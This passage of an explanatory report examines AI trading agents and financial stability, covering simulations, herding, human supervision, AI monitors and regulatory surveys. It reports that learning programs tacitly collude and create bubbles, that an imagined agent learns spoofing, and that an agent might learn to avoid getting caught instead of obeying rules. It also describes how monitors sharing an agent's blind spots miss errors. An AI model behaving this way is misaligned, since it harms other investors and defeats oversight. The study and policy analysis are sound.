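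### People fail in crises too

One could reply that people lack this experience too. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves point out that the crises of 1763, 1914 and 1929 happened without computers. In 1987, mutual fund customers added to the selling by withdrawing their money after prices fell, without following any formula.

Danielsson argues that people differ more from one another than copies of a model do, so they are less likely to all run at once. This is plausible, but he offers little measurement to support it, and frightened people can act very much alike, as they do in bank runs. The study of the Swiss franc is better evidence for human traders, though it covers only one event in one market.

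People have a clearer advantage over algorithms when the rules or the goal need to change. Before US markets opened on 20 October 1987, the Federal Reserve announced that it would supply the financial system with the liquidity it needed. The announcement changed what banks and traders could expect from one another, and it didn't require a better forecast of share prices. No portfolio insurance program had the authority to make that change.

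### What monitoring and stress tests can detect

A firm can look for signs that its rule no longer fits the market by comparing recent data and results with those it used to build the rule. This practice, called drift monitoring, works well for gradual changes, such as the quant strategy's shrinking returns, but it takes time. In 2006 the strategy earned 0.15% a day on average, with a standard deviation of 0.52%. If its true average had dropped to zero, a firm would have needed about (2 × 0.52 / 0.15)² = 48 trading days to distinguish the change from chance. If the average had only halved, the firm would have needed about 192 days.

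A sudden break leaves no such time. The simulated strategy made money on 6 August 2007, the day before its losses began, so a check of daily results would have found nothing wrong. An alarm would have sounded by Thursday, 9 August, but the manager couldn't have known from it whether the strategy had stopped working or another fund was selling, and the two called for opposite responses. If many firms sell in response to similar alarms, they can also cause the rush to sell that the alarms were meant to help them avoid.

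Researchers have looked for earlier warnings in crypto prices, such as "critical slowing down", in which a system takes longer and longer to settle after small disturbances. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) reports that this sign was missing from prices before two of seven large cascades, including the one in October 2025. A companion paper, *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), finds that the warning signs differ from one cascade to the next. It also lacks the most relevant data, because Binance, a large crypto exchange, no longer publishes records of individual liquidations.

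Firms can use stress tests to work out what a rule would do in a given situation without waiting for it to happen. In 2014, a currency broker could have calculated how much it would lose if the euro fell to 1.00 franc, without knowing how likely that was. An adviser insuring $1 billion of shares in 1987 could have calculated that the rule in the earlier example would require it to sell $300 million of shares after a 10% fall.

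The adviser's own records couldn't show that the whole industry would try to sell $18 billion. A test of one firm usually takes market prices as given, so it leaves out the effect of other firms doing the same thing. The Brady Commission recommended that authorities collect information across related markets, which would let them add up the sales. Even then, a test has to assume how firms will behave under stress, and Danielsson thinks they may not know this themselves. He is also wary of using AI to invent the scenarios, since it is most likely to give confident nonsense where it has little data.

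Goodhart's law applies to stress tests as well. If a regulator always tests for a 20% fall in shares, a firm can move its risk into something the test leaves out. Danielsson warns that AI will be good at finding such gaps. Regulators can change the scenarios without notice, but that makes results harder to compare from year to year.

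## What changes when the algorithm learns or reasons for itself?

An adviser in 1987 could calculate how much a portfolio insurance program would sell after a 10% fall, because somebody had written the rule down. When a program learns or reasons for itself, people give it a goal, such as the highest profit after trading costs, or an instruction in plain English instead of a rule, and the program works out what to do in each situation.

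To find out what an algorithm that learns or reasons for itself would do after a 10% fall, its owner has to test it under those conditions, usually in a simulation. The result may also depend on the other programs in the market. Programs that learn by trial and reward adapt to one another's orders, while programs built on language models may react to the same news in the same way.

### Learning by trial and reward

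In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each and gradually favours the ones that paid best. Q-learning is one of the simplest forms. The program keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation, and each round goes like this:

1. The program notes the situation, such as the last price and what it knows about the share.
2. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random to see what happens.
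3. It observes its profit and the new situation.
4. It updates the estimate for the action it took:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + γ × best estimate in the new situation)

Here α sets how much one round can change the estimate, and γ sets how much later profits count. The random tries usually become rarer over time, and the program settles into a fixed pattern of choices. The formula has no term for rivals, but the program adapts to them because their orders affect its profits.

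In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) put several such programs into a simulated market. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, describes the market as a repeated, more general version of a 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle. Some speculators know what a share is worth, other people trade for unrelated reasons, and the price depends on everyone's combined orders. An informed trader has a reason to keep orders small, because a large order moves the price and reveals what the trader knows.

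Suppose a share trades at $10.00 but is worth $11.20, and two programs have that information. Every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by one cent, and both pay the final price.

| | A buys | B buys | Final price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 40,000 | 40,000 | $10.80 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Both hold back | 30,000 | 30,000 | $10.60 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
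| Only B holds back | 45,000 | 30,000 | $10.75 | $20,250 | $13,500 |

Both programs earn more if both hold back, but each can earn even more by buying extra while the other holds back, so in a single round they should end up competing. Dou and colleagues found that their programs instead learned to keep profits above the competitive level, without any agreement, communication or intent.

### Two routes to the same profits

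One route relies on punishment. If program A buys 45,000 shares, program B detects a price of $10.75 instead of $10.60 and can respond by buying 40,000 in each of the next two rounds. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. A gains an extra $2,250 at first, but then earns at most $16,000 instead of $18,000 in each of those two rounds, a total loss of at least $4,000. Programs that have met this response often enough learn to buy less.

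It works only if B can tell from the price that A bought more. If other people's trades typically move the price by two cents, a 15-cent surprise stands out, but if they move it by 50 cents, B can't tell A's order from random trading. Dou and colleagues found price-trigger strategies when this random trading was limited and many investors traded without considering information about the share's value. In the example, these investors keep the price from jumping as soon as the programs start to buy.

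The other route needs no punishment, only bad luck. Suppose that both programs compete, and A's estimates are correct: $16,000 for buying 40,000 shares and $15,000 for buying 30,000. Then the share unexpectedly loses $1 of value just after A buys 40,000, which turns its $16,000 profit into a $24,000 loss. If α is 0.1 and the program ignores later profits, its new estimate is

0.9 × $16,000 + 0.1 × (−$24,000) = $12,000

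A now switches to 30,000 shares. It rarely tries the larger order again, so it may never correct the estimate that one unlucky loss lowered. An estimate raised by good luck does get corrected, because the program keeps using that order size and sees more results. Bad luck also hurts large orders more, since the same $1 drop would have lowered the estimate for 30,000 shares by only $3,000. Over many rounds, both programs drift towards small orders and earn $18,000 each.

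Dou and colleagues call this an over-pruning bias. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, describes it as a learning bias that the programs share. More random trading makes punishment harder but over-pruning more likely, so the programs can earn high profits in both quiet and noisy markets.

Other investors bear the cost. In the example, the price moves two-thirds of the way to the share's true value when both programs compete, but only halfway when both hold back. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech on AI and financial stability, Hall (2024) reported that the programs' profits came close to those of a full cartel in some settings, and that both liquidity and the information in prices declined.

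### Would real trading programs learn this?

Economists disagree about how far these simulations apply to real markets, and part of the disagreement is over what "collusion" means. A common definition requires a scheme that rewards firms for keeping prices favourable and punishes those that don't. Price triggers meet that definition, unlike over-pruning. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, rejects the word altogether, questioning how there can be collusion without an agreement.

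The right remedy depends on why profits are high. If the cause is poor learning, profits should shrink as firms build better programs. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) cites work in which apparent collusion came from simple algorithms that explored too little, and disappeared with more sophisticated ones. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) reports that, in a simplified pricing game, apparent collusion could also disappear when researchers changed how fast the programs learned.

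Better programs may, however, learn to punish each other for departing from a pattern that benefits both. In an execution game, two programs each have to sell a block of the same share. Each can gain by selling before the other pushes the price down, but both get better prices if neither rushes. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) trained programs with deep neural networks, which can represent far more situations than a table can. When one program departed from the pattern they had learned, the other's response punished it. The paper also describes earlier experiments in which programs more often reached the outcome that benefits both when they could see past prices and their own past actions. Memory is a standard feature of a good trading system, so improving a program could make this behaviour more likely.

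In this game the higher profits aren't obviously harmful. If two pension funds sell patiently instead of racing to sell first, their members gain and the price falls less abruptly, although buyers lose the chance of a bargain.

The main reason for doubt is that simulated Q-learners typically need a very large number of rounds to settle, and real markets change in the meantime. A firm could train its program in a simulator, but the program would learn to cooperate with simulated rivals, and a competitor's program trained elsewhere might respond differently. Firms also made little use of these methods when Hall gave his speech. He cited a survey by the Dutch regulator, which found that proprietary trading firms mostly used simple statistical models to make predictions from the order book, though most thought reinforcement learning might be promising in future.

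These studies show that programs can learn to hold back together without anyone telling them to, which a regulator looking for messages between firms would miss. But none of the studies uses records of real trading, so they don't show whether or how often this happens in real markets.

### Learning to profit from instability

Similar programs can also learn to make prices less stable. Suppose a share worth $10 trades at $12. A trader who bets on a fall profits if others do the same, but loses money if they keep buying and the price rises to $14. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) summarises two 2026 papers by Dou and co-authors on this problem. In one, depending on market conditions, programs with imprecise information either failed to coordinate, which steadied prices, or learned to ride the bubble together, which pushed prices further from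 their true value.

In the other paper, the programs could plan ahead. In markets where many other investors bought after prices rose and sold after they fell, the programs learned to create bubbles and then exploit them. They went further than the traders who sold ahead of the portfolio insurers in 1987, who only took advantage of selling that was already coming.

Hall illustrates a similar danger with "Flo", an imaginary program that trades on predictions of what other traders will do. Flo might learn that an unstable market offers the best profits, and so make any shock worse. Its owner could watch it for years without finding out, because the behaviour would appear only during a shock. A stress test might reveal it, so Hall wants tests to examine how a program responds to extreme situations as well as how much money it loses in them.

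People can have the same incentive, and rules against market abuse already apply to them. Hall suggests training the programs on regulators' rule books, using a method like the one the AI company Anthropic published in 2022, which trains a model to follow written principles. Firms would also need to check that a program had learned to obey the rules and not just to avoid getting caught.

### What three language models did with a stock

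A language model can make trading decisions without learning by trial and error. Its user describes the situation in words, and the model replies with a decision based on patterns in its training text. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, measured such decisions by three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-v4-flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Each prompt told the model that it held 300 shares of a company and asked it to buy, sell or hold. The prompts varied four things:

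- the company, which was Microsoft, JPMorgan or ExxonMobil;
- the price change over the last five minutes, from −6% to +6% in nine steps;
- whether the position was new or had already lost 3%;
- whether there was an unsourced report that US regulators were investigating the company's accounts.

The researchers asked each model about each of 108 situations three times. After the report, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time, and Luna sold in 77% of cases. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole position.

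Without the report, the models behaved quite differently. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had fallen 6% and the position was already losing money. Gemini bought in up to 67% of cases when the position was new, but sold in up to 33% once the position was losing.

The wording of the news made little difference. Luna and DeepSeek also sold in most cases after a report of weaker expected earnings or a chief executive's resignation. They did so even when the prompt was structured like a team of AI analysts with a risk manager, a common design for trading agents.

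### From one decision to a crash

One investor who sells 300 shares on a worrying report may be making a mistake but won't move a market. To see what happens when many agents do it, Wang and Saxena built a simulated market for one share worth $100. Value traders buy below $100 and sell above it, trading 80 shares a second for each dollar of difference. Price impact rises up to fivefold as the market becomes more volatile. Each agent holds 300 shares and makes a decision every four minutes, about as long as a popular open-source agent design took to make one. The agents' decisions follow the probabilities measured in the three models.

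The researchers ran each setting 50 times, with three different shocks:

- a false report about the company, which reaches 14 out of 15 agents;
- a sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes, which lowers the price by 2.6% without any agents;
- a larger sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes, which lowers the price by 9.2% without any agents, about as far as prices fell in May 2010.

They counted a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. The table shows what agents following DeepSeek's decisions did to the market.

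| Number of agents | Runs with a flash crash after the false report | Average deepest fall in the 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9.2% |
| 200 | 92% | 13.8% |
| 400 | 100% | 17.3% |
| 800 | 100% | 23.7% |

The share of runs that crashed after the report rose abruptly, from 2% with 100 agents to 30% with 150. The results for Luna and Gemini were within eight percentage points of these, because all three models usually sell on bad news.

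The speed of the selling mattered more than its size. Two hundred agents own 60,000 shares, half the number sold in the ten-minute sale, which lowered the price by only 2.6%. That sale averaged 200 shares a second, and value traders will buy that many when the price is about $2.50 too low. The agents sell within four minutes, or 250 shares a second on average, which by itself would lower the price by about $3. But each agent sells everything in one order, so several large orders sometimes arrive in the same second, and the resulting volatility increases the price impact of the orders that follow. When the researchers removed that increase, 200 agents no longer caused a crash, although 400 still did.

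Agents also turned smaller shocks into crashes without any false news. With 300 DeepSeek agents, the ten-minute sale became a flash crash in 94% of runs, because the agents began to sell once their positions were losing money. Gemini agents bought some of the shares as the price fell, so it took 800 of them to reach a similar rate. Luna agents had no effect because they do not respond to price changes.

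### Why faster models made it worse

When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, the 2010-sized crash deepened from 17.3% to 35.9%. Deciding faster may still help a single agent in a large market escape a crash.

The value traders' buying rule gives a rough explanation. If all 400 agents sell their combined 120,000 shares over four minutes, they sell 500 a second, and value traders buy them at about $6 below the price the share would otherwise have. If the agents sell within one minute, they sell 2,000 a second, but buyers take just as long to find, so the discount has to be $25. In the simulation, the agents deepened the fall by 8 percentage points at the slower speed and 27 at the faster one.

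Much of the loss here comes from the agents' own selling, so speeding up every agent only makes the same sales happen in less time. In the race to cancel stale quotes, by contrast, a market maker who reacts sooner avoids a loss that someone else was about to cause.

### Price bands, freezes and two kinds of loss limit

Wang and Saxena then tested controls that work without input from the language model. A freeze blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. A hard limit caps each position and stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3%. A source check lets an agent act on news only if a second source confirms it. Wang and Saxena also added the moving price bands that US exchanges use for large companies' shares. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

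| Control | False report | Ten-minute sale | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange price bands | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limit that stops trading | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

In 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents, the price bands never paused trading after the false report. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, slowly enough for the bands to move down with the price. In the 2010-sized crash, the bands paused trading twice per run and prevented about half of the extra fall.

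The hard limit worked well when falling prices made the agents sell. It worked less well after the false report, when the agents sold before they had lost anything, and 6% of those runs still crashed. The source check stopped sales based on the report but not those based on prices.

The most useful result for designers came when the researchers replaced the limit that stops trading at a 3% loss with a stop-loss that sells at the same point. With the stop-loss, 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price down by more than half, because each round of sales pushed more agents past the 3% threshold. An investor buying a trading agent would probably find the stop-loss more reassuring. It does protect one investor in a large market, as portfolio insurance did, but it becomes dangerous when hundreds of agents trading the same share have one.

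An agent that stops trading leaves its owner holding shares that may really be worth less. The researchers tested this by lowering the share's true value by 8%. Without controls, the agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their investors did worse than if they had held their shares. With the freeze and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. But the test assumes that the value falls only once. If it kept falling for days, an investor whose agent had stopped at 3% could lose much more than one whose agent had sold.

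Freezes can also be false alarms. In an hour without any shock, 400 Gemini agents triggered the freeze 2.4 times on average, because their own purchases after small dips moved the price. At that rate, there would be about 16 freezes in a US trading day of six and a half hours. A less sensitive threshold cut the average to 1.5 an hour.

### How far the experiment reaches

The simulated market is thin, so selling about $12 million of shares over ten minutes moves the price by 2.6%. The number of agents needed for a crash rose roughly in proportion to the market's depth, and a market five times as deep needed 1,500 agents. The results therefore apply more to smaller companies' shares than to Microsoft's.

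The agents are also deliberately simple. Each holds the same share, and most receive the same report at the same moment and act on it without asking their owner. Giving the agents different decision times, from one to ten minutes, made a large difference. With 400 agents, only 13% of runs then crashed after the false report, but with 600, 97% did. Splitting each sale into four orders prevented crashes with 200 agents but not with 400.

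Some results depend on only a few answers from the models. The researchers had nine answers for each market situation. When they resampled those answers, the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned the ten-minute sale into a crash ranged from 0% to 100%. The false-report result is much more reliable. In a separate check, Luna itself made the decisions during the simulation, and nine of ten runs with 200 agents crashed.

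The freeze probably looks better in this simulation than it would in a real market. The value traders always have money and never withdraw, so freezing every agent removes very little liquidity from the market. Real market makers do withdraw, and a freeze that also stopped AI market makers could deepen the fall, like the market-wide AI switch in the earlier example.

Such agents are already in use. Robinhood, a US broker popular with small investors, had reported more than 150,000 accounts traded by AI agents by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena. About 1% of these accounts could supply the 1,500 agents in the deeper market if they all held the same stock and used the same model, but there is no evidence that they do. In June 2026, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about AI agents trading through brokers, including some about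 herding.

A broker's ordinary pre-trade controls wouldn't help much, because each sale of 300 shares is worth about $30,000 and looks normal. The researchers reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents and found none that described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. Seven had released code, but none of it enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. These are research prototypes, so companies that sell agents to the public may have added such controls.

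### Do language models act alike?

Herding is when many traders or programs take the same action at the same time, either because they copy each other or because they respond alike to one signal. The three models above herded on bad news but not on falling prices, so mixing them in one market helped only in some cases. After the false report, a mixed group of 200 agents crashed the market in 92% of runs, the same rate as DeepSeek agents alone. In the 2010-sized crash, a mixed group of 400 deepened the fall to 12.8% instead of 17.3%, because a third of them followed Luna and ignored the price.

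Changing the instructions had mixed results too. The researchers told some agents to act as long-term savers or value investors, and others as day traders or trend followers. With 200 DeepSeek agents, this cut crashes after the report to 4% of runs. But Luna's trend followers sold when prices fell, which Luna hadn't done with the original prompt, so 400 Luna agents now made the 2010-sized crash worse. Greater variety makes agents less likely to act together, but it can also introduce a harmful strategy.

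Other research suggests that models from different companies share many errors. Wang and Saxena cite a finding that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. If every pair of forecasters has errors with the same correlation ρ, the usual formula for n forecasters is

independent equivalents = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With n = 10, a result of 1.4 implies ρ is about 0.68. Adding more forecasters of the same kind would hardly help, because even a million would be worth less than 1.5 independent ones. The researchers also cite a market simulation by Ross and colleagues in which more capable models acted more alike, so better models may not solve the problem.

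However, AI traders may not all act alike. A simple trading rule uses prices that everybody can see, while a language model can also read court filings, customer reviews or a fund's own research. Two funds that give the same model different documents may well reach different conclusions. Hall accepts that AI traders could be as diverse as people if they used different data and settings and aimed for profits over different periods.

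Hall doubts that this diversity would last. In his speech, a second imaginary program, "Val", estimates what assets are really worth. If one version of Val earns more than the others, investors move their money to it and other firms copy its design, until most of the market relies on similar programs. People vary partly because nobody can read everything, and programs that can would lack this source of variation. Hall compares this with the 1990s, when banks and hedge funds copied the methods of Long-Term Capital Management until the crisis of 1998. He expects AI to make markets more diverse at first and less so later, but he presents this as intuition.

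In the simulation, varying the decision times prevented more crashes after the false report than varying the models did. This fits the argument in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) that the risk to the financial system depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how varied and closely connected the agents are and how firms control them. Sharing a supplier is one way agents can be connected. Aldridge and Krawciw point out that a supplier's update to a model can change a fund's trading without triggering any of the fund's alerts. If hundreds of funds use the model, their trading could all change on the same day.

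### What central banks are watching

Officials have become more concerned as agents have spread. In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026, Jakubowski reports, Hall was warning that autonomous trading agents could behave collusively and amplify volatility. The two statements are compatible, since the later one concerns what agents could do.

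US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr raised similar concerns that month. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that he was worried about herding and about self-learning algorithms that manipulate markets. He also warned that agents acting for bank customers could speed up a bank run. If thousands of agents moved their owners' savings within minutes, a sound bank could run out of cash before its managers had time to respond.

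The Bank of England told Parliament in April 2026 that it was working with other authorities to test how AI agents might affect trading, with a focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Its main joint effort is BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), which is building a simulated market where language models act as portfolio managers. The project will compare them with managers that follow fixed rules under the same conditions and look for what makes their decisions more or less alike.

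According to a BIS poster, the project will examine whether agents amplify stress and which interventions change their behaviour. It was still under way in June 2026, and its page listed no results. Its agents divide a portfolio between investments, so the simulation should show whether they sell the same assets together over days or weeks. It may not capture a sudden crash like the four-minute one in Wang and Saxena's market.

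## Can people supervise decisions they are too slow to make?

People can supervise a program by approving each of its actions, by watching it and stepping in when something looks wrong, or by setting limits before it starts. Engineers often call approval a "human in the loop" and watching a "human on the loop". In fast trading, people can't approve each trade, and a person watching usually reacts only after the first losses, so the limits have to provide most of the protection. But many other financial actions are slow or rare enough for a person to approve each one.

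### How many reviewers would it take?

A simple calculation gives the number of people needed to approve everything a program does:

reviewers = actions per second × seconds per review

The table applies it to four kinds of action. The rates and review times are assumptions, chosen to be roughly realistic.

| Action | How often | Time per review | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A market-making program changes a quote | 500 a second | 10 seconds | 5,000 |
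| An execution algorithm sends a child order | 1 a minute | 30 seconds | Half of one person's time |
| A dealer submits a parent order | 10 an hour | 3 minutes | Half of one person's time |
| A trader asks for a higher hard limit | 1 a week | 1 hour | One hour a week |

Hiring 5,000 people still wouldn't help the market maker, because each approval would take far longer than a race to cancel a stale quote.

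In the pension fund's sale, by contrast, one person could approve all 300 child orders in two and a half hours of work, spread over the five-hour sale. That would be a poor use of time, because the orders are nearly identical sales of 200 shares and the reviewer would probably stop reading them.

Averages also hide queues. If requests arrive at random and some reviews take longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before a review starts:

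wait = s × u / (1 − u)

Here, s is the average review time and u is the share of the day the reviewer is busy. With three-minute reviews and ten requests an hour, u is 0.5 and the average wait is three minutes. At 19 requests an hour, u is 0.95 and the wait is 57 minutes. At 20 or more, the queue keeps growing. Requests tend to multiply when markets are turbulent, so approval is slowest on the days when a delay costs the most. The reviewer is also tempted to clear the queue by reading less.

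A firm can avoid this by reviewing only large or unusual actions. If a broker handles 10,000 parent orders a day and 1% of them exceed $5 million, one person can review those 100 orders in five hours, at three minutes each. Regulators have begun to accept that they can't require more review than this. CNA reported that Breeden, in her June speech, doubted that a person could approve every action an agent takes.

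### Why watching is hard

When a firm stops approving every action, it usually asks somebody to monitor the system instead. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about automated industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this often works badly. Designers automate the routine work and leave operators with the tasks they couldn't automate, which tend to be the hardest. The operators are also less practiced than before, because they used to learn by doing the routine work.

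People also stop paying attention. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms are meant to solve this, but when faults are rare, most alarms are false. Suppose a desk sends 50,000 orders a day and its alert system wrongly flags one in 1,000. That makes 50 false alerts a day, or 12,500 a year. If the desk has one real fault a year, a person who dismisses every alert will be right more than 99.99% of the time. Staff at Knight and Citigroup overlooked plenty of accurate warnings.

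Being out of practice matters most when people have to take over from algorithms, as some market makers did in May 2010. One of Bainbridge's ironies is that the most reliable systems need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene. A trading firm could have dealers work part of an order by hand each week and rehearse using the kill switch, but both cost money, and in most years the firm would not see the benefit.

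People can also trust a machine too much. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by a private standards body for wholesale markets, includes a hypothetical case in which an AI system summarizes a firm's notes on its clients. When a client asks for a price, the system might flag that the client has been trading less and recommend a worse price. FMSB warns that the trader may come to rely on these summaries without applying any judgment. After 500 summaries that were fine, reading the client's file before accepting the next one feels like a waste of time.

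Bainbridge also warned that an automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. An execution algorithm that sells less whenever its price impact rises may seem to be working well all day but finish with half the order unsold. She concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. A dealer's screen could therefore show how far the program is behind schedule, as well as the prices it is getting.

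Limits can make up for some of these weaknesses by giving people time to respond. If a firm can afford to lose $500,000 on one fault and its staff need ten minutes to stop it, the limits have to keep losses below $50,000 a minute. Knight lost about $10 million a minute, 200 times that rate.

### What traders on the floor added

People may still contribute something when machines do most of the trading, and the pandemic provided an unusual test of this. The New York Stock Exchange still has a trading floor where brokers handle clients' orders in person, alongside the computers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020), the exchange's owner announced the floor's closure on 18 March 2020, after several employees tested positive for Covid-19. The floor closed on 23 March, and a smaller number of traders returned on 26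 May.

Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, estimated what the market lost in between. Comparing shares before and after the closure would have measured mostly the pandemic, so they used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change in the affected shares − change in the control shares

For example, if the average spread rose by 7 basis points in shares that depended on the floor and by 6.8 in comparable shares that didn't, the estimated effect of the closure would be 0.2 basis points.

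Spreads and pricing errors (temporary gaps between prices and lasting values) both grew relative to the control shares. The University at Buffalo (2023), where Roesch worked, reported from an earlier version of the study that these errors rose by 2–6%. The effect was modest, since an error of 10 cents would have become 10.2 to 10.6 cents.

Roesch's two explanations were that people on the floor pass on information in a way that electronic trading can't, and that clients can give a broker some freedom in handling an order. The researchers also compared two different kinds of partial reopening of the floor and concluded that meeting in person helped traders share information.

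The timing of the closure is a weakness, because on the same day the Federal Reserve announced open-ended bond purchases and the S&P 500 reached its lowest close of the pandemic. If the announcement affected the two groups of shares differently, the estimated effect of the floor would wrongly include that difference. Studying the reopenings as well reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The study also provides little evidence about supervision, because floor brokers take part in trading, talk to clients and know why somebody wants to sell, instead of watching algorithms. It supports giving people discretion over large or awkward orders, where their information is useful, but it doesn't show that a person watching a dashboard adds anything.

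### What firms let AI agents do

The Bank of England and the FCA's October 2026 survey asked financial firms how much freedom they give AI agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the answers:

| Level of autonomy | What the agent does | Firms using it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Helps a person who makes the decision | 80% |
| Bounded action | Acts within rules set beforehand | 46% |
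| Conditional autonomy | Acts, but needs a person's approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Broad autonomy | Starts and carries out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one firm can use agents at several levels. At most 9% of firms used agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive actions such as executing trades, making payments or approving outcomes for customers.

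Only 105 of the 196 responding firms completed the full survey with the detailed questions about agents, so 2% means about two firms and 9% about nine. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the results describe only the firms that took part. The percentages also count firms, not agents or money. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that ten respondents accounted for 43% of the AI systems in the survey, so a change at one or two large banks could matter more than a change in any of these percentages.

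The answers also don't measure how much trading is automated, since conventional algorithms already place most orders. Claims about individual firms are similarly ambiguous. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Financial Times report, says JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't allow AI to decide trades on its own. That presumably refers to newer AI systems that choose what to buy or sell, not to execution algorithms.

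Nearly all the firms in the survey had AI policies, and many required human approval before deployment, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews. For systems they had built themselves, 77% relied on deep technical understanding, compared with 24% for systems from outside suppliers. A firm that lets an agent act within rules relies on somebody to notice when the rules no longer fit, and many firms seem to have put less effort into this than into the initial approval.

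A month later, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee wrote in the *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control agents, both individually and in interacting groups, and linked this to growing cyber and operational risks. According to Business Quarter, the Committee also thinks firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, for whom and with what authority. Without that information, staff may not know which program to stop, as happened at Knight.

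### Thresholds, monitors and explanations

The Financial Stability Board (2026), which coordinates financial regulators across countries, proposed 12 voluntary "sound practices" for AI in June 2026. TechCentral (2026) reports that the Board suggests setting clear limits on what an AI agent can do and requiring human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a set value. Firms could also adapt the controls they use for staff and treat agents as "synthetic employees".

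The comparison with employees is useful up to a point. Banks have always supervised human traders by setting limits and checking results, rather than approving each trade. In a November speech, according to Legal 500, Hall described a "new age of delegation" but observed that delegates have always been able to pursue the wrong aims. Unlike an employee, though, an agent can be copied. If a bank runs 200 copies of an agent, each with a $1 million limit, it has authorised $200 million of trades, and the copies may all make the same mistake.

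Approval thresholds, like loss caps, have to cover running totals as well as single transactions. If the threshold is $1 million per transaction, an agent can move $45 million without human approval by making 50 payments of $900,000.

The Board's proposals leave open who watches the actions below the threshold. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes the Board's advice as shaped by how little people can review at scale. An AI monitor can read every order without a lapse in attention, but it may share the agent's blind spots. Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake in one action out of 1,000, and a monitor catches 90% of mistakes. One harmful action in 10,000 then gets through. If the monitor runs on the same model and relies on the same false news report, it might catch only 20% of those mistakes, and eight in 10,000 would get through.

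For trading, FMSB instead wants the last checks before orders reach the market, such as price collars and caps on orders and positions, to stay outside the AI layer. It doesn't expect AI to take over supervision soon, and says that using AI inside the controls could create new risks for the financial system. The two approaches are compatible if AI monitors only raise alarms or block orders, and simple fixed limits still apply when a monitor misses something.

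FMSB's most debatable argument is that firms should concentrate on monitoring what models produce, because attempts to explain their inner workings will reach practical limits as the models become more complex. A firm can compare a model's price forecast with the actual price a minute later, even if nobody can say why the model made that forecast. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports a similar view from its meetings with bankers and insurers in late 2025. Several participants argued for more testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes, because they thought understanding how a complex model turns inputs into outputs wasn't tenable.

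These firms have an interest in rules they can meet cheaply, but the argument is sound where feedback is quick. It is weaker for harm that doesn't show up in the obvious results. FMSB itself imagines a market-making agent that learns spoofing because it helps the agent's other orders to trade. A monitor that tracked only profits and trading costs would rate this agent highly, so somebody has to think of checking the cancelled orders. Unfair prices are also hard to spot, because each quote can look reasonable until the firm compares quotes across hundreds of clients.

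A firm therefore still needs a rough explanation, such as which data an agent uses and what would make it sell, even if it can't trace every decision. ESMA already expects firms to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, which goes further than FMSB's approach. Hong Kong's securities regulator puts more weight on consequences. According to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查*, the regulator wants controls proportionate to an agent's permissions and potential impact, and doesn't require a person to approve every output or action.

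### Which actions need a signature?

The pension fund's sale shows how a firm could apply these ideas. This time, an AI agent sells the 60,000 shares, at about $10 each. Approving an action is worthwhile if

p × c × L > cost of the review + cost of the delay

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, c is the chance that the reviewer notices and L is the loss this would prevent.

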